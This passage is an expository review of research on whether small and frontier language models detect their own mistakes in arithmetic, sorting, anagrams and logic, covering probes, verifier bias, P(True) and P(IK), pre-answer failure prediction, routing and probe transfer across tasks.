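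If timing were the whole explanation, models that compute the sum earlier should catch more of the consistent errors. Phi-3-Mini fits this prediction, since the correct result is partly readable in its middle layers and it caught the most. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fits less well, because it caught the fewest even though a probe could also read the correct result from its middle layers with moderate success.

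The best evidence for the timing explanation comes from a patch that adds the computed result from a later layer to an earlier one. When the model predicts the digit after the 1 in "16", its hidden state contains information about the correct digit, 3, by layer 22. The text has an incorrect 6 instead. Bertolazzi and colleagues added the layer-22 state from the 1 to the layer-1 state at the 6, so the middle layers had access to both the computed and the written digit.

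The patch raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on consistent errors from 12% to about 93%. Accuracy on errors in the equation alone did not fall much, so the patch did not simply overwrite the information the model needed for its usual check. The same kind of patch helped Qwen2.5-Math and Phi-3-Mini considerably but Llama only modestly. Bertolazzi and colleagues attribute Llama's smaller gain to the simplicity of the method. Another possible reason is that Llama does not split numbers into single digits, so the patch had no separate second digit to act on.

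### Information that the check does not use

Together, the two studies suggest that a model can contain enough information to detect an arithmetic error without using it when it checks for errors. Both studies tested Phi-3-Mini. Sun and colleagues could detect the model's errors on three-digit sums more than 90% of the time from its last layers, but in Bertolazzi and colleagues' experiment, the model handled only 41% of consistent errors correctly.

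The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies examined different kinds of errors. Bertolazzi and colleagues planted mistakes in sums that the models always get right, so the late layers held a reliable result to check against. Sun and colleagues studied Gemma's and Phi-3's own errors, where the late layers contain signs of both the correct digit and the wrong one. Neither study tested whether sending information from late layers to earlier ones would help a model notice its own mistakes.

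Small models also leave information unused when they compare numbers. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), a linear probe could identify the larger of two numbers from the models' hidden states, but when the numbers were in different notations, the models' stated answers were right only 50% to 70% of the time. Like the true-digit probe, this one detects only information about the answer.

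Writing the sum out again could have the same effect as the patch. Once the model has written "5 + 8 = 13", the 13 is part of the text and enters at the first layer, where the consistency heads can compare it with the earlier 16. This should work well for planted errors in easy sums but help much less with a model's own errors, because the model may repeat the mistake, as Gemma usually did when Sun and colleagues had it redo a flagged step. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues had already asked larger models to judge their own arithmetic answers. Similar gaps between solving and checking occur on other tasks, such as sorting.

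### Short sums and current systems

All the models in these two studies date from 2024 and have fewer than 4 billion parameters. Three-digit sums are too easy to test a current frontier model, which can also write out its reasoning or use a calculator. Neither study shows whether larger models use consistency heads, or whether their middle layers have access to a computed result. Bertolazzi and colleagues used only sums of two single digits, all of which a model may well have memorized.

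Addition still produces errors in stronger models when the numbers are long enough. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) studied sums with 15 "close carries", columns where it is easy to get the carry wrong. About one column in five is of this kind, so these sums typically had 75 digits. The paper compares the models' errors with a simple random process, in which a model fails at each close carry with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of getting a sum with *n* close carries right is then

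(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the chance *p* of an error on each close carry is 2%, a sum with one close carry is correct 98% of the time, and a sum with 15 close carries is correct only 74% of the time.

The researchers tested whether a simple process could explain the errors by recording how many close carries each model got right before its first mistake. The process did not fully explain every model's behaviour. Where it does, the sum determines how likely a failure is, but not whether a particular attempt will fail or at which column. A baseline that uses only the input could then estimate the 74% success rate but could not identify the 26% of sums that go wrong. A probe that identified them would have detected something more than difficulty, so long sums would be a better test of the two-probe detector than the short ones on which Sun and colleagues developed it.

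## Sorting, anagrams and checking a proposed answer

Checking a sorted list takes less work than sorting it, and checking an anagram takes far less work than solving one, whereas a program has to do the addition to check a sum. Researchers can therefore use sorting and anagrams to test whether a model that fails to find the right answer can still recognize a wrong one.

### Two checks for a sorted list

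A correct answer to a sorting task must list the items in order and contain exactly the input items, each as many times as in the input. Suppose a model has to sort 4, 1, 3, 1 and returns 1, 3, 4. The order is right, but a 1 is missing. A program that checks only the order would accept this answer, and so would one that also confirms that 1, 3 and 4 all appear. To catch the error, the program has to count the copies of each number. The answer 1, 3, 1, 4 has the right items but in the wrong order.

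Checking a sorted list of *n* items is fast. It takes *n* − 1 comparisons between neighbours to confirm the order and a tally to confirm that the items are unchanged. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) is a test that generates fresh problems so that models can't have memorized the answers. It verifies sorting by direct computation in time proportional to the length of the list.

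Herbold (2025), in *SortBench*, gave seven models lists of 2 to 256 items and scored the two requirements separately:

order score = 1 − (share of all pairs out of order + share of neighbouring pairs out of order) ÷ 2

item score = 1 − (items added + items missing) ÷ (2 × input length).

The answer 1, 3, 4 has an order score of 1 and an item score of 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. The overall score is the average of the two, with a penalty for bad formatting, so this wrong answer would get 0.94. A high SortBench score therefore doesn't mean that a model sorted most lists correctly.

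These are the results for the basic tasks, which used whole numbers, decimals and English words without duplicates:

| Model | Order score | Item score |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.997 | 0.970 |
| GPT-4o | 0.986 | 0.955 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.998 | 0.912 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.992 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.978 | 0.888 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.989 | 0.709 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 0.823 | 0.694 |

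All seven models were better at putting items in order than at keeping the right items. On diagnostic lists that were already in order or contained every item twice, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost the same item score, 0.913, but a perfect order score, so its errors did not come from comparing items. GPT-4o scored 0.998 on both measures, so duplicates rarely caused it to make errors. On the longest lists, some models' order scores rose while their item scores fell sharply, because they returned sorted lists of the wrong items.

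Newer models still have trouble reproducing a list. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings of two symbols, such as 0s and 1s, and to turn comma-separated measurements into a Python list. All three made errors on a substantial share of the inputs, and their accuracy often fell well below 50% on longer inputs. In one test, the researchers repeated a short pattern until the string was 1,000 tokens long, then flipped some of the tokens at random. The more repetitions they left intact, the less often the models copied the string exactly.

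Wen and colleagues suggest that a model finds its place in the input by looking for a stretch that resembles what it has just written. If the same stretch occurs many times, the model can resume at the wrong one. This might also explain some of the cases where models drop or repeat items when sorting. But the researchers did not test sorting, and they chose repetitive inputs, so the failure rates they report don't apply to ordinary lists.

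### When reasoning helps with sorting

In *Empirical Computation* (2025, revised 2026), Tang, Liu and Böhme tested Gemma 4 26B on sorting lists of random numbers. In their results section, the model without reasoning sorted lists of 50 integers correctly about half the time. Their introduction gives over 90% for lists of 50 and 58% for lists of 150. These accounts conflict, possibly because one is left over from an earlier version. With reasoning on, accuracy stayed above 90% at every length they could test.

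Reasoning rarely helped models count rows of identical items. A list of different numbers is easier to work through in writing because each number helps the model keep its place. When Gemma sorted without reasoning, its errors included adding numbers that were not in the input, omitting or repeating numbers, and leaving lists partly out of order.

The way the numbers are written also matters. Gemma sorted more than 95% of lists of 20 numbers correctly when they were written as English words, but less than 1% when they were written as German words. Tang and colleagues found that accuracy was generally higher for languages that are common on the internet, but this seems a weak explanation for the German result, since German is fairly common online. German puts the units before the tens (42 is "two-and-forty"), which may make the words harder to compare by value.

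Reasoning can also lead a model away from the task. One SortBench task was to sort number words such as "one" and "three-thousand" alphabetically. The reasoning model o3-mini often converted the words to integers, sorted those and returned them in place of the words. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes noted correctly that the order should be alphabetical and then sorted by numerical value anyway. It also wrote out some lists repeatedly to check for errors, and Herbold observed that this made the results worse because each new copy was another chance to lose an item. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was longest, on average, when its output contained no readable list, so its length would have given some warning to a user who could see it.

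### Why anagrams require search

Sorting has a known procedure that always reaches the answer, but solving an anagram requires a search. The six letters of *rdnega* have 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 possible orders, only a few of which are words. Ten different letters have more than 3.6 million. A program can avoid trying them all by looking up the letters in alphabetical order, *adegnr*, in an index of dictionary words sorted the same way, but building that index means going through the whole dictionary first. Checking a proposed answer takes only a letter comparison and one dictionary look-up.

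Checking an anagram may be harder for a language model than for a program. The model can reject "garned" as an English word using only its vocabulary, but to reject "ranger" as an anagram, it has to know the letters in both that word and the original. Those letters aren't directly visible in the model's tokens, so it could fail to notice a wrong anagram for the same reason it miscounts letters.

Tang and colleagues tested a number puzzle that, like anagrams, is harder to solve than to check, but doesn't depend on spelling. Gemma had to choose numbers from a list so that they added up to a given total. Ten numbers allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 selections, but checking one only requires adding it up. Without reasoning, Gemma almost never succeeded once the list had ten numbers, although it could sort much longer lists. With reasoning, it solved more than 90% of the puzzles. Written reasoning lets a model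 try a selection, add it up and reject it if the total is wrong, which works only if the model can recognize a failed attempt.

Few studies since OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, which included word-scrambling tasks, report separate results for anagrams. *See the Text* (2025) used 3,200 scrambled words, such as "nad" for "and", to compare giving a model text as ordinary tokens with giving it text as an image. The best accuracy was 12.5%. When the same small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, was tested both ways, its accuracy was only 0.93 percentage points higher with images. Seeing the letters was evidently not enough for a model of this size, but the result doesn't show what frontier models can do.

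In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 38 tasks, including word unscrambling. After each answer, the model rated its confidence, the effort the task had taken, its ability and several other qualities from 1 to 10. Ratings of effort and ability usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did. On the easier set of tasks, which included the anagrams, the best rating had an average AUROC 8 to 10 points higher than confidence. But these figures pool many kinds of task, so they don't show whether a model can tell which of its anagram answers are right.

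### Finding the first mistake in a sorting trace

A more direct test is to show a model a worked solution and ask where it goes wrong. For *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 300 step-by-step solutions to word-sorting problems that Google's PaLM 2 wrote. In one, PaLM 2 had to sort "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". In its fourth step, it gave the order as "credulity", "phone", "ponderosa", leaving out "hypochlorite". It restored the missing word in the next step, and its final list was correct.

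This final list would pass the two-part check, so finding the mistake requires reading the steps. At least three non-experts marked each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. A model scored a point only if it identified the first wrong step or correctly reported that there was none.

GPT-4 had the best result on the sorting solutions, scoring 44% when it judged one step at a time and 35% when it judged the whole solution at once. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 11.3% on whole solutions. Since 34 of the 300 solutions had no mistake, a model that never reported one would also score 11.3%. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score is therefore no evidence that it could find mistakes, though it doesn't prove that the model accepted every solution. PaLM 2 scored between 12% and 16% on the solutions it had written itself.

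Judging each step separately gives a model more chances to find a mistake but also more chances to raise a false alarm. If a model wrongly rejects 5% of good steps, it will accept a faultless twelve-step solution only 0.95¹² = 54% of the time. Tyen and colleagues found such a trade-off, as accuracy on faultless solutions fell considerably under the more elaborate methods. When they told models where the mistake was, the models could often correct it. A small classifier trained on other kinds of task located mistakes better than a large model asked directly, so the solutions contained clues that the large model was not using in its verdicts.

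*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) included these sorting solutions in a harder test. On the word-sorting task, o3-mini scored highest at 77.5%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 68%, while GPT-4o scored 22%. These scores don't measure mistake-finding alone, because the task also includes sorting words by an altered alphabet.

A related task in the same test consists entirely of finding mistakes in solutions that close a sequence of brackets. DeepSeek-R1 scored 56% on it, o3-mini 55% and GPT-4o 8%. Models trained to reason were already much better at finding mistakes in early 2025. Current models have probably improved further, though there seem to be no newer published scores for the sorting solutions alone.

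In the altered-alphabet exercise, Gemini 2.0 Flash overlooked its own error. It had to sort words in an alphabet with *s* and *i* moved to the end. It wrote out the new alphabet correctly, then returned the words in ordinary alphabetical order, with "immemorial" before "madeira". Checking the answer against the alphabet it had written a few lines earlier would have revealed the mistake.

### A verifier that always answers YES

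A model that accepts every proposed answer may still have information about which ones are wrong. In the clearest example, from Villuri and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 logic problems, although half of the proposed conclusions did not follow from the premises. Each invalid conclusion differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, such as an added negation.

The problems had 30 logical structures, each written out for 20 topics. The researchers trained their probe on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for all 30, so that recognizing a familiar structure would not help. The probe still reached an AUROC of 0.964 and classified 90% of the conclusions correctly, while the model's own answers were correct 50% of the time.

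To see where the information was lost, they looked at the *margin* between the scores of the two possible answers:

*m* = logit(YES) − logit(NO).

When the model has to choose between the two words, it answers YES if *m* is above zero. All 1,200 margins were above zero, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above it. Yet valid conclusions tended to have larger margins than invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.887.

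Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 3.6 and 3.1, and two invalid ones have margins of 2.7 and 2.2. With a cut-off of zero, the model answers YES to all four and gets half of them right. A cut-off of 2.93 would make all four answers correct without changing how the model ranks the conclusions. Villuri and colleagues fitted a cut-off of about 2.93, which raised accuracy to 81% rather than 100% because the real margins of valid and invalid conclusions overlap. Using the median margin as the cut-off worked equally well and required no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid.

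A comparison between a probe and a model's answers can therefore exaggerate how much information the model contains but doesn't express. Researchers fit a probe's cut-off to labelled examples, but the model's answers always use a cut-off of zero, even if the model is strongly biased towards one word. In this experiment, the probe was 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's answers, but correcting the model's cut-off removed 31 of those points. Only the remaining 9 reflect information that the probe could extract and the margin did not contain. In the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, the AUROC was 0.980 for the margin and 0.989 for the probe, so the probe added almost nothing.

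Solved examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as the new cut-off. With four examples, the average margin fell to almost zero and accuracy rose to about 82%, but the margin's AUROC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples mainly corrected the bias towards YES and did little to improve the model's judgement of the logic. Across 90 combinations of model and prompt wording, accuracy tended to be lower the further the average margin was from zero (rank correlation −0.93).

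A biased cut-off could explain some of the failures in earlier experiments. The models that answered "1" to nearly every letter-counting question might have been biased towards that digit. Researchers could test this by subtracting a constant from the score of "1", choosing the constant on one set of words and measuring accuracy on another. The small models that accepted planted arithmetic errors may also have been biased towards "valid", as well as having consistency heads that compare only the written numbers. The P(True) method of Kadavath and colleagues avoids a fixed cut-off by using the probability of the verdict "True" as a score.

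### What the threshold does not explain

Some failures remain after the bias is removed. The 4-billion-parameter model answered 82 of the 1,200 questions incorrectly, and a probe gave the right verdict on 63% of those. When the researchers replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the AUROC of this model's margin fell to 0.03 in one arrangement. The model had ranked the conclusions almost perfectly but in reverse, so changing the cut-off could not correct its answers.

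Villuri and colleagues also had the smallest model check the final position of an ant after a series of moves on a grid. It again answered YES every time. For paths of two or three moves, the AUROC was 0.59 for the margin and 0.70 for the probe, so the hidden states contained information that was largely missing from the output scores. For longer paths, both were close to chance, at 0.54 and 0.58, so the method doesn't always find hidden knowledge when a model gives the same answer to everything.

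The high AUROC on the logic problems also overstates how well the model checks an argument. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.96 with them. Much of the signal came from how plausible the conclusion sounded by itself. The premises mattered more when the false conclusion used the same words as the true one but swapped their roles. In those cases, removing the premises lowered the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.59.

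### Correcting the bias when sorting

A bias towards "yes" also causes problems when a program sorts a list by asking a model to compare two items at a time. A model may answer yes to both "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?". Lall, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Algorithms*, correct for this by asking both questions and combining the probabilities of "yes":

*p*(X larger) = [*p*(yes to the first) + 1 − *p*(yes to the second)] ÷ 2.

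If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7, the result is (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6. The shared preference for "yes" cancels out and leaves a weak preference for X. The correction greatly improved accuracy when the model had to sort sets of 100 product reviews by rating. As with the always-YES model, the output probabilities contained a better answer than the plain verdicts.

If the model only compares pairs, an ordinary program moves the items and cannot drop or add any, so the output is also guaranteed to pass the second sorting check. When Lall and colleagues asked models for the whole sorted list at once, they had to delete duplicates from the output and append the missing items.

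### A signal that changes the verdict

No published study appears to have probed hidden states for correctness on anagrams or sorting. The closest is *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025), which examines a model trained to solve CountDown puzzles, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. As with anagrams, there are many combinations to try, but each is easy to check. After an attempt, the model writes a verdict that begins with "this" if it has found a solution or "not" if it hasn't.

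The researchers trained linear probes on hidden states from just before the verdict to predict whether the model had found a solution. Adding the probes' directions to the hidden states could make the model report success after a failed attempt, or failure after a successful one. This is causal evidence that information along these directions affects the verdict. Most of the counting and arithmetic probes lack such evidence.

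The signal is about the model's own attempt, so it is closer to a correctness signal than what a probe for the true count or digit detects. It need not be privileged self-knowledge, because anyone can compare the result of the attempt in the text with the target. The probe may also be detecting something simpler, the verdict the model is about to give. If the model's verdicts are usually right, "has found a solution" and "is about to report one" are nearly the same label, and changing either signal could change the verdict.

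Wrong anagram solutions that a model accepts would show whether a probe detects correctness or the verdict the model is about to give. Suppose a model unscrambles *rdnega* as "garned" on one attempt and "garden" on another, and calls both correct. The probe should score "garden" higher if it detects correctness, but give both the same score if it detects the verdict.

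## Predicting success before the answer is written

The CountDown probe read a model's hidden states after the model had attempted the task. Researchers have also tried to predict success earlier, from the question alone or from the first few words of reasoning. Early predictions would be more useful because a program could send a question to a stronger model instead of waiting for a wrong answer. But they are based on little besides the question, so their accuracy is more likely to come from detecting how difficult the question is.

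### P(True) and P(IK)

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues introduced one measure for judging a proposed answer and another for predicting success before answering. *P(True)* is the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer to a question is true or false. The researchers used answers sampled from the same model. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated, but adding examples improved its calibration. P(True) also improved on short-answer tasks when the prompt listed several of the model's own attempts. For 33 + 4, the prompt might list 37, 37, 40, 36 and 37, then ask whether 37 is right.

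P(True) can differ between two answers to the same question, so it can reflect more than the question's difficulty. However, the model estimates it by reading a finished answer, with no explicit way to tell whether it wrote that answer itself. Accurate P(True) scores show that a model can recognize right answers, but they needn't depend on anything that happened while the model was producing the answer.

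*P(IK)*, where IK stands for "I know", is a forecast of how likely the model is to answer a question correctly. To train it, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the fraction that were right as the target, so a question with 20 right answers had a target of 67%. All 30 answers to a question share one forecast. The researchers added an extra output that converts the hidden state at the question's last token into a probability, and trained the whole model along with it. Because this training can change what the hidden states contain, P(IK) is not a probe in the usual sense.

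The researchers then applied the trivia-trained forecast to other tasks. These are the AUROCs for their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters:

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

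The forecast trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions better than it ranked trivia questions, but it was only moderately useful for code. Its probabilities were poorly calibrated on new tasks and mostly too low. On arithmetic, its Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, was 0.194, compared with 0.042 after training on arithmetic. Always forecasting 50% would give 0.25.

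The arithmetic result doesn't require self-knowledge. The examples in the paper's prompts include 33 + 4 and 33 × 849, and anyone can tell which one a model is more likely to get wrong. P(IK) for an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article containing the answer came before the question. The article made the question easier, so a signal that measured only difficulty would have risen too.

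Kadavath and colleagues tested this explanation with two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. They compared the models' forecasts on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's average forecast was higher for the questions that only it got right. Model A's average was 46% on the 650 questions that only A got right and 41% on the 826 that only B got right. Model B's averages for the same two groups were 41% and 48%. If P(IK) measured only a difficulty common to both models, both would have had the higher average forecast on the same group.

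The forecasts therefore contain some information specific to each model, but differences of 5 to 7 points are small. In a second test, model B learned to forecast its own success better than model A learned to forecast B's (AUROC 0.872 against 0.846), but the two were equally good at forecasting A's. P(IK) is best described as a signal of question difficulty that also depends slightly on the model.

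### Probes that read only the question

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, left the models unchanged and trained linear probes on hidden states at the end of the prompt, before any output. They used several sets of math problems and one of programming problems. For comparison, they trained a classifier on each question's word counts, weighted by TF-IDF, which gives rare words more influence.

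On mathematics, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.84 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 0.79 for the 7-billion-parameter version, while the word counts reached only 0.64 and 0.68. On programming problems, the probes scored 0.91 and 0.90 for two Qwen coding models, compared with 0.86 and 0.84 for the word counts. For a third model, a small one trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the word counts did about as well as the probe. The wording of a programming problem evidently contains much of the information that predicts success.

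The researchers then tested whether the probes detect what people find hard, using about 4,000 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) with difficulty ratings calculated from students' results. They measured agreement with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Probes predicted the human ratings with a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but the models' own success rates with only 0.40 to 0.64. Even so, a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's success predicted that model's failures better than the human ratings did.

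The model's representation of difficulty therefore differs from what students find difficult. The difference grew when GPT-OSS reasoned for longer. The correlation between the probe's forecasts and the human ratings fell from about 0.65 at low reasoning effort to 0.45 at high effort, as the model solved more problems that students find hard.

Changing how a model generates its answers also seemed to change how predictable its success was. For GPT-OSS, the probes' average AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. The separate results show where the fall came from:

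| Problems in the test set | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (5,000) | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| GSM8K (1,319) | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| AIME (30) | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Average of the three | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| AMC (2,975), not in the average | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

Most of the fall in the average comes from the AIME contest, where the model at high effort got only one or two of the thirty problems wrong, too few for a reliable AUROC. There was no fall on MATH. The AMC problems are better evidence that longer reasoning can make success harder to predict from the question.

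The same small test set affects the comparison between greedy generation, where the model always takes the most probable token, and majority voting, where it samples five answers and the most common one counts. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average AUROC was 0.84 with greedy generation and 0.76 with voting, but on MATH alone it was 0.84 with both methods.

Like P(IK), these probes give the same forecast for every attempt at a question, so they detect how difficult the question is for the model. Another model's hidden states might predict the same failures, so outperforming human difficulty ratings doesn't show that the model has privileged self-knowledge.

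### Sending questions to the right model

A program that chooses among models needs only a difficulty signal. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each of five options, two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS at three levels of effort. For each question, the program picked the option with the highest value of

*p* − λ*c*,

where *p* is the forecast chance of success, *c* is the cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. Take λ = 0.1, a small model with a cost of 0.1 and a large one with a cost of 1. If the forecasts are 0.90 and 0.95, the small model wins by 0.89 to 0.85. If they are 0.30 and 0.80, the large model wins by 0.70 to 0.29.

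On MATH, this routing matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS at high effort and cost about 70% less. But high effort is expensive, and using medium effort for every question was slightly cheaper than routing ($11.78 against $12.56) and nearly as accurate (91.4% against 92.1%). On the thirty problems of AIME 2025, routing saved about a third of the cost without losing accuracy. On GSM8K, sending every question to Qwen2.5-Math-7B was just as accurate as routing and slightly cheaper.

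### The first words of reasoning

Once a model starts writing, two attempts at the same question can have different hidden states. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained probes to predict success from the first few tokens of reasoning on 1,500 MATH problems, half easy and half hard. After four tokens, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.84. A predictor using the model's uncertainty about its next token and the length so far reached at most 0.59.

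Difficulty could account for most of this result. One of the two models, Qwen3-8B, solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. In a random pair of a right and a wrong answer, the right one is therefore to an easy problem and the wrong one to a hard problem 59.5% of the time. Both are from the same group 35.5% of the time. A label that says only "easy" or "hard" would have an AUROC of

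0.595 + 0.355 ÷ 2 = 0.77.

When David tested the groups separately, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones. Each group still mixes two levels of difficulty, so the probe could still be partly detecting difficulty. David limited answers to 512 tokens, and more than a third reached that limit. Some were probably wrong only because the model had not finished. If so, the probe was partly predicting length.

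Jan Kirin handled these problems more carefully in a later study, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. The study used a 2.6-billion-parameter model that applies the same 48 layers four times to each token. The model had to decide from a few facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown, and a program marked the answers.

An earlier version of the study read the hidden states up to the line where the model gives its final answer. Kirin later found that in 56% of the readable answers, the model had already stated the correct conclusion in its reasoning, so the probe might simply have been checking that conclusion. The new test used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and left out answers that had already stated a conclusion.

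On the first set of questions, the hidden states predicted success with an AUROC of 0.758. The output probabilities of the 48 tokens gave 0.515, and word counts from the question and those tokens gave 0.641. Kirin also trained DeBERTa, a separate language model, to make the prediction from the same text, and it reached 0.770. The test included only 45 wrong answers, so the difference between DeBERTa and the hidden states is well within the margin of error. The hidden states evidently contained information that word counts missed, but a stronger text model could extract about as much from the text.

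Difficulty was a strong predictor here too. Prompt length and the number of proof steps gave an AUROC of 0.686 without any information from the model. On a second set of 1,164 questions, output probabilities and simple facts about the question did as well as the hidden states (0.681 against 0.683). The gain of about 0.05 reported earlier came from combining the hidden states with those other predictors, and its 95% interval, −0.006 to 0.109, includes zero. Across questions, these results are consistent with a signal that mostly reflects difficulty.

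### Comparing two answers to the same question

To rule out question difficulty as an explanation, Kirin compared attempts at the same question. The model answered each question four times, with some randomness. The probe scored the first 48 tokens of each attempt, and the test counted how often a right attempt scored higher than a wrong attempt at the same question. Ties counted as half, so a probe that measured only difficulty would score 50%.

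The probe ranked the correct attempt higher in 74% of 73 pairs it had not been trained on (95% interval, 64% to 83%). Output probabilities combined with facts about the question did so in 52%. The probe's result is better evidence of a correctness signal than any forecast from the question alone, because the probe's score depends on the attempt.

However, the probe may be detecting early signs that the model will rush to an answer, more than signs that the answer will be wrong. In 78% of all the pairs for this task, the wrong attempt went on to state its answer sooner than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. Word counts alone ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly, so the signs of rushing were also visible in the text.

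The result has not yet been clearly reproduced in other settings. The probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on GSM8K and 57% on another version of the same model, and neither figure is clearly different from chance. Kirin also pushed the model's hidden states along directions that earlier probes had identified, but this did not consistently change the model's success. There is therefore no evidence that the model uses this information.

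### Why probes fail on new tasks

A general correctness signal should work on tasks the probe has never seen. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for one in six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states of trivia questions each model answered correctly, did the same for the questions it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction:

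*w* = μ(right) − μ(wrong).

The forecast for a new question is the position of its hidden state along the direction *w*. This direction transferred well to simple arithmetic such as 5 plus 2, with AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.86, but on the word problems in GSM8K its AUROCs were only 0.50 to 0.60. P(IK) trained on trivia had also done well on arithmetic and poorly on word problems.

Success on GSM8K is partly predictable. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on GSM8K itself reached 0.78, while Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got 0.60 with the trivia direction. The two studies prompted the model differently, but the gap suggests that different information predicts success on trivia and GSM8K.

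One reason is that a probe learns whatever separates right from wrong answers in its training questions. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues asked one model for the birth years of notable people, the highest-scoring correct answers were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Fame is a good predictor of whether a model can answer a biographical question, but not of whether it can solve a word problem. The trivia direction therefore seems to track the difficulty of factual questions. Directions trained on the smaller, specialized sets of questions were mostly perpendicular to one another, which suggests that each depended partly on features specific to its own set. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) likewise found that probes trained on different tasks overlapped little and that a mixture of several probes did not transfer reliably.

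In *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) tested probes that predict whether Gemma 3 4B will answer incorrectly, using nine collections of medical questions and five of reading comprehension. A probe's average AUROC fell from 0.624 to 0.558 when it moved from one medical collection to another, and from 0.759 to 0.709 when it moved from one reading collection to another. Between medicine and reading, AUROC averaged 0.500 in one direction and 0.489 in the other, no better than guessing.

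Each hidden state contained 2,560 numbers, about as many as there were training questions, so a probe could easily learn the topics and style of a particular collection. Training on several collections at once and keeping only 250 of the numbers, chosen at random, raised the AUROC on an unseen collection from 0.627 to 0.678 for medicine and from 0.763 to 0.788 for reading. Choosing the numbers carefully helped little more than choosing them at random. One method picked the 250 that seemed most consistent across the medical collections, but about nine-tenths of those were associated with errors in some of the eight training collections and with right answers in others.

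These probes detected neither a correctness signal common to both tasks nor a general signal of difficulty. Within each task, they could be succeeding by detecting the kinds of question Gemma tends to get wrong. The medical results are also less certain than those from a checkable task, because another language model graded the answers.

Transfer also varies between models. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, probes for a Llama model kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common outcome when tested on other sets of questions. Probes for a Gemma model did worse than that guess on average in the same test, although on questions like those they were trained on, their advantage was the largest of the three models tested.

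Simple facts about a question can predict success on new kinds of problem better than the model's hidden states can. When Villuri and colleagues had models write a logical conclusion themselves, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and prompt length, outperformed every pre-answer probe on this test.

Better training data may help probes work on new questions. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) balanced the training examples so that probes could not rely on other properties of the answers instead of correctness. These probes did better than ordinary ones in five of six tests on new sets of questions, but they also read a different token, so the balancing may not explain all of the improvement.

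### Using features that cause the answer

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) proposed using as features only the parts of the hidden state that the model relies on to reach its answer, because those should still matter when the wording changes.

In one of their tasks, the model must say whether a price lies within a range. It can do this by comparing the price with each limit and answering yes only if the price is within both. The researchers start from such an algorithm and search for the part of the hidden state that holds each intermediate result. They confirm the location with activation patching, copying only that part from one prompt's run into another's.

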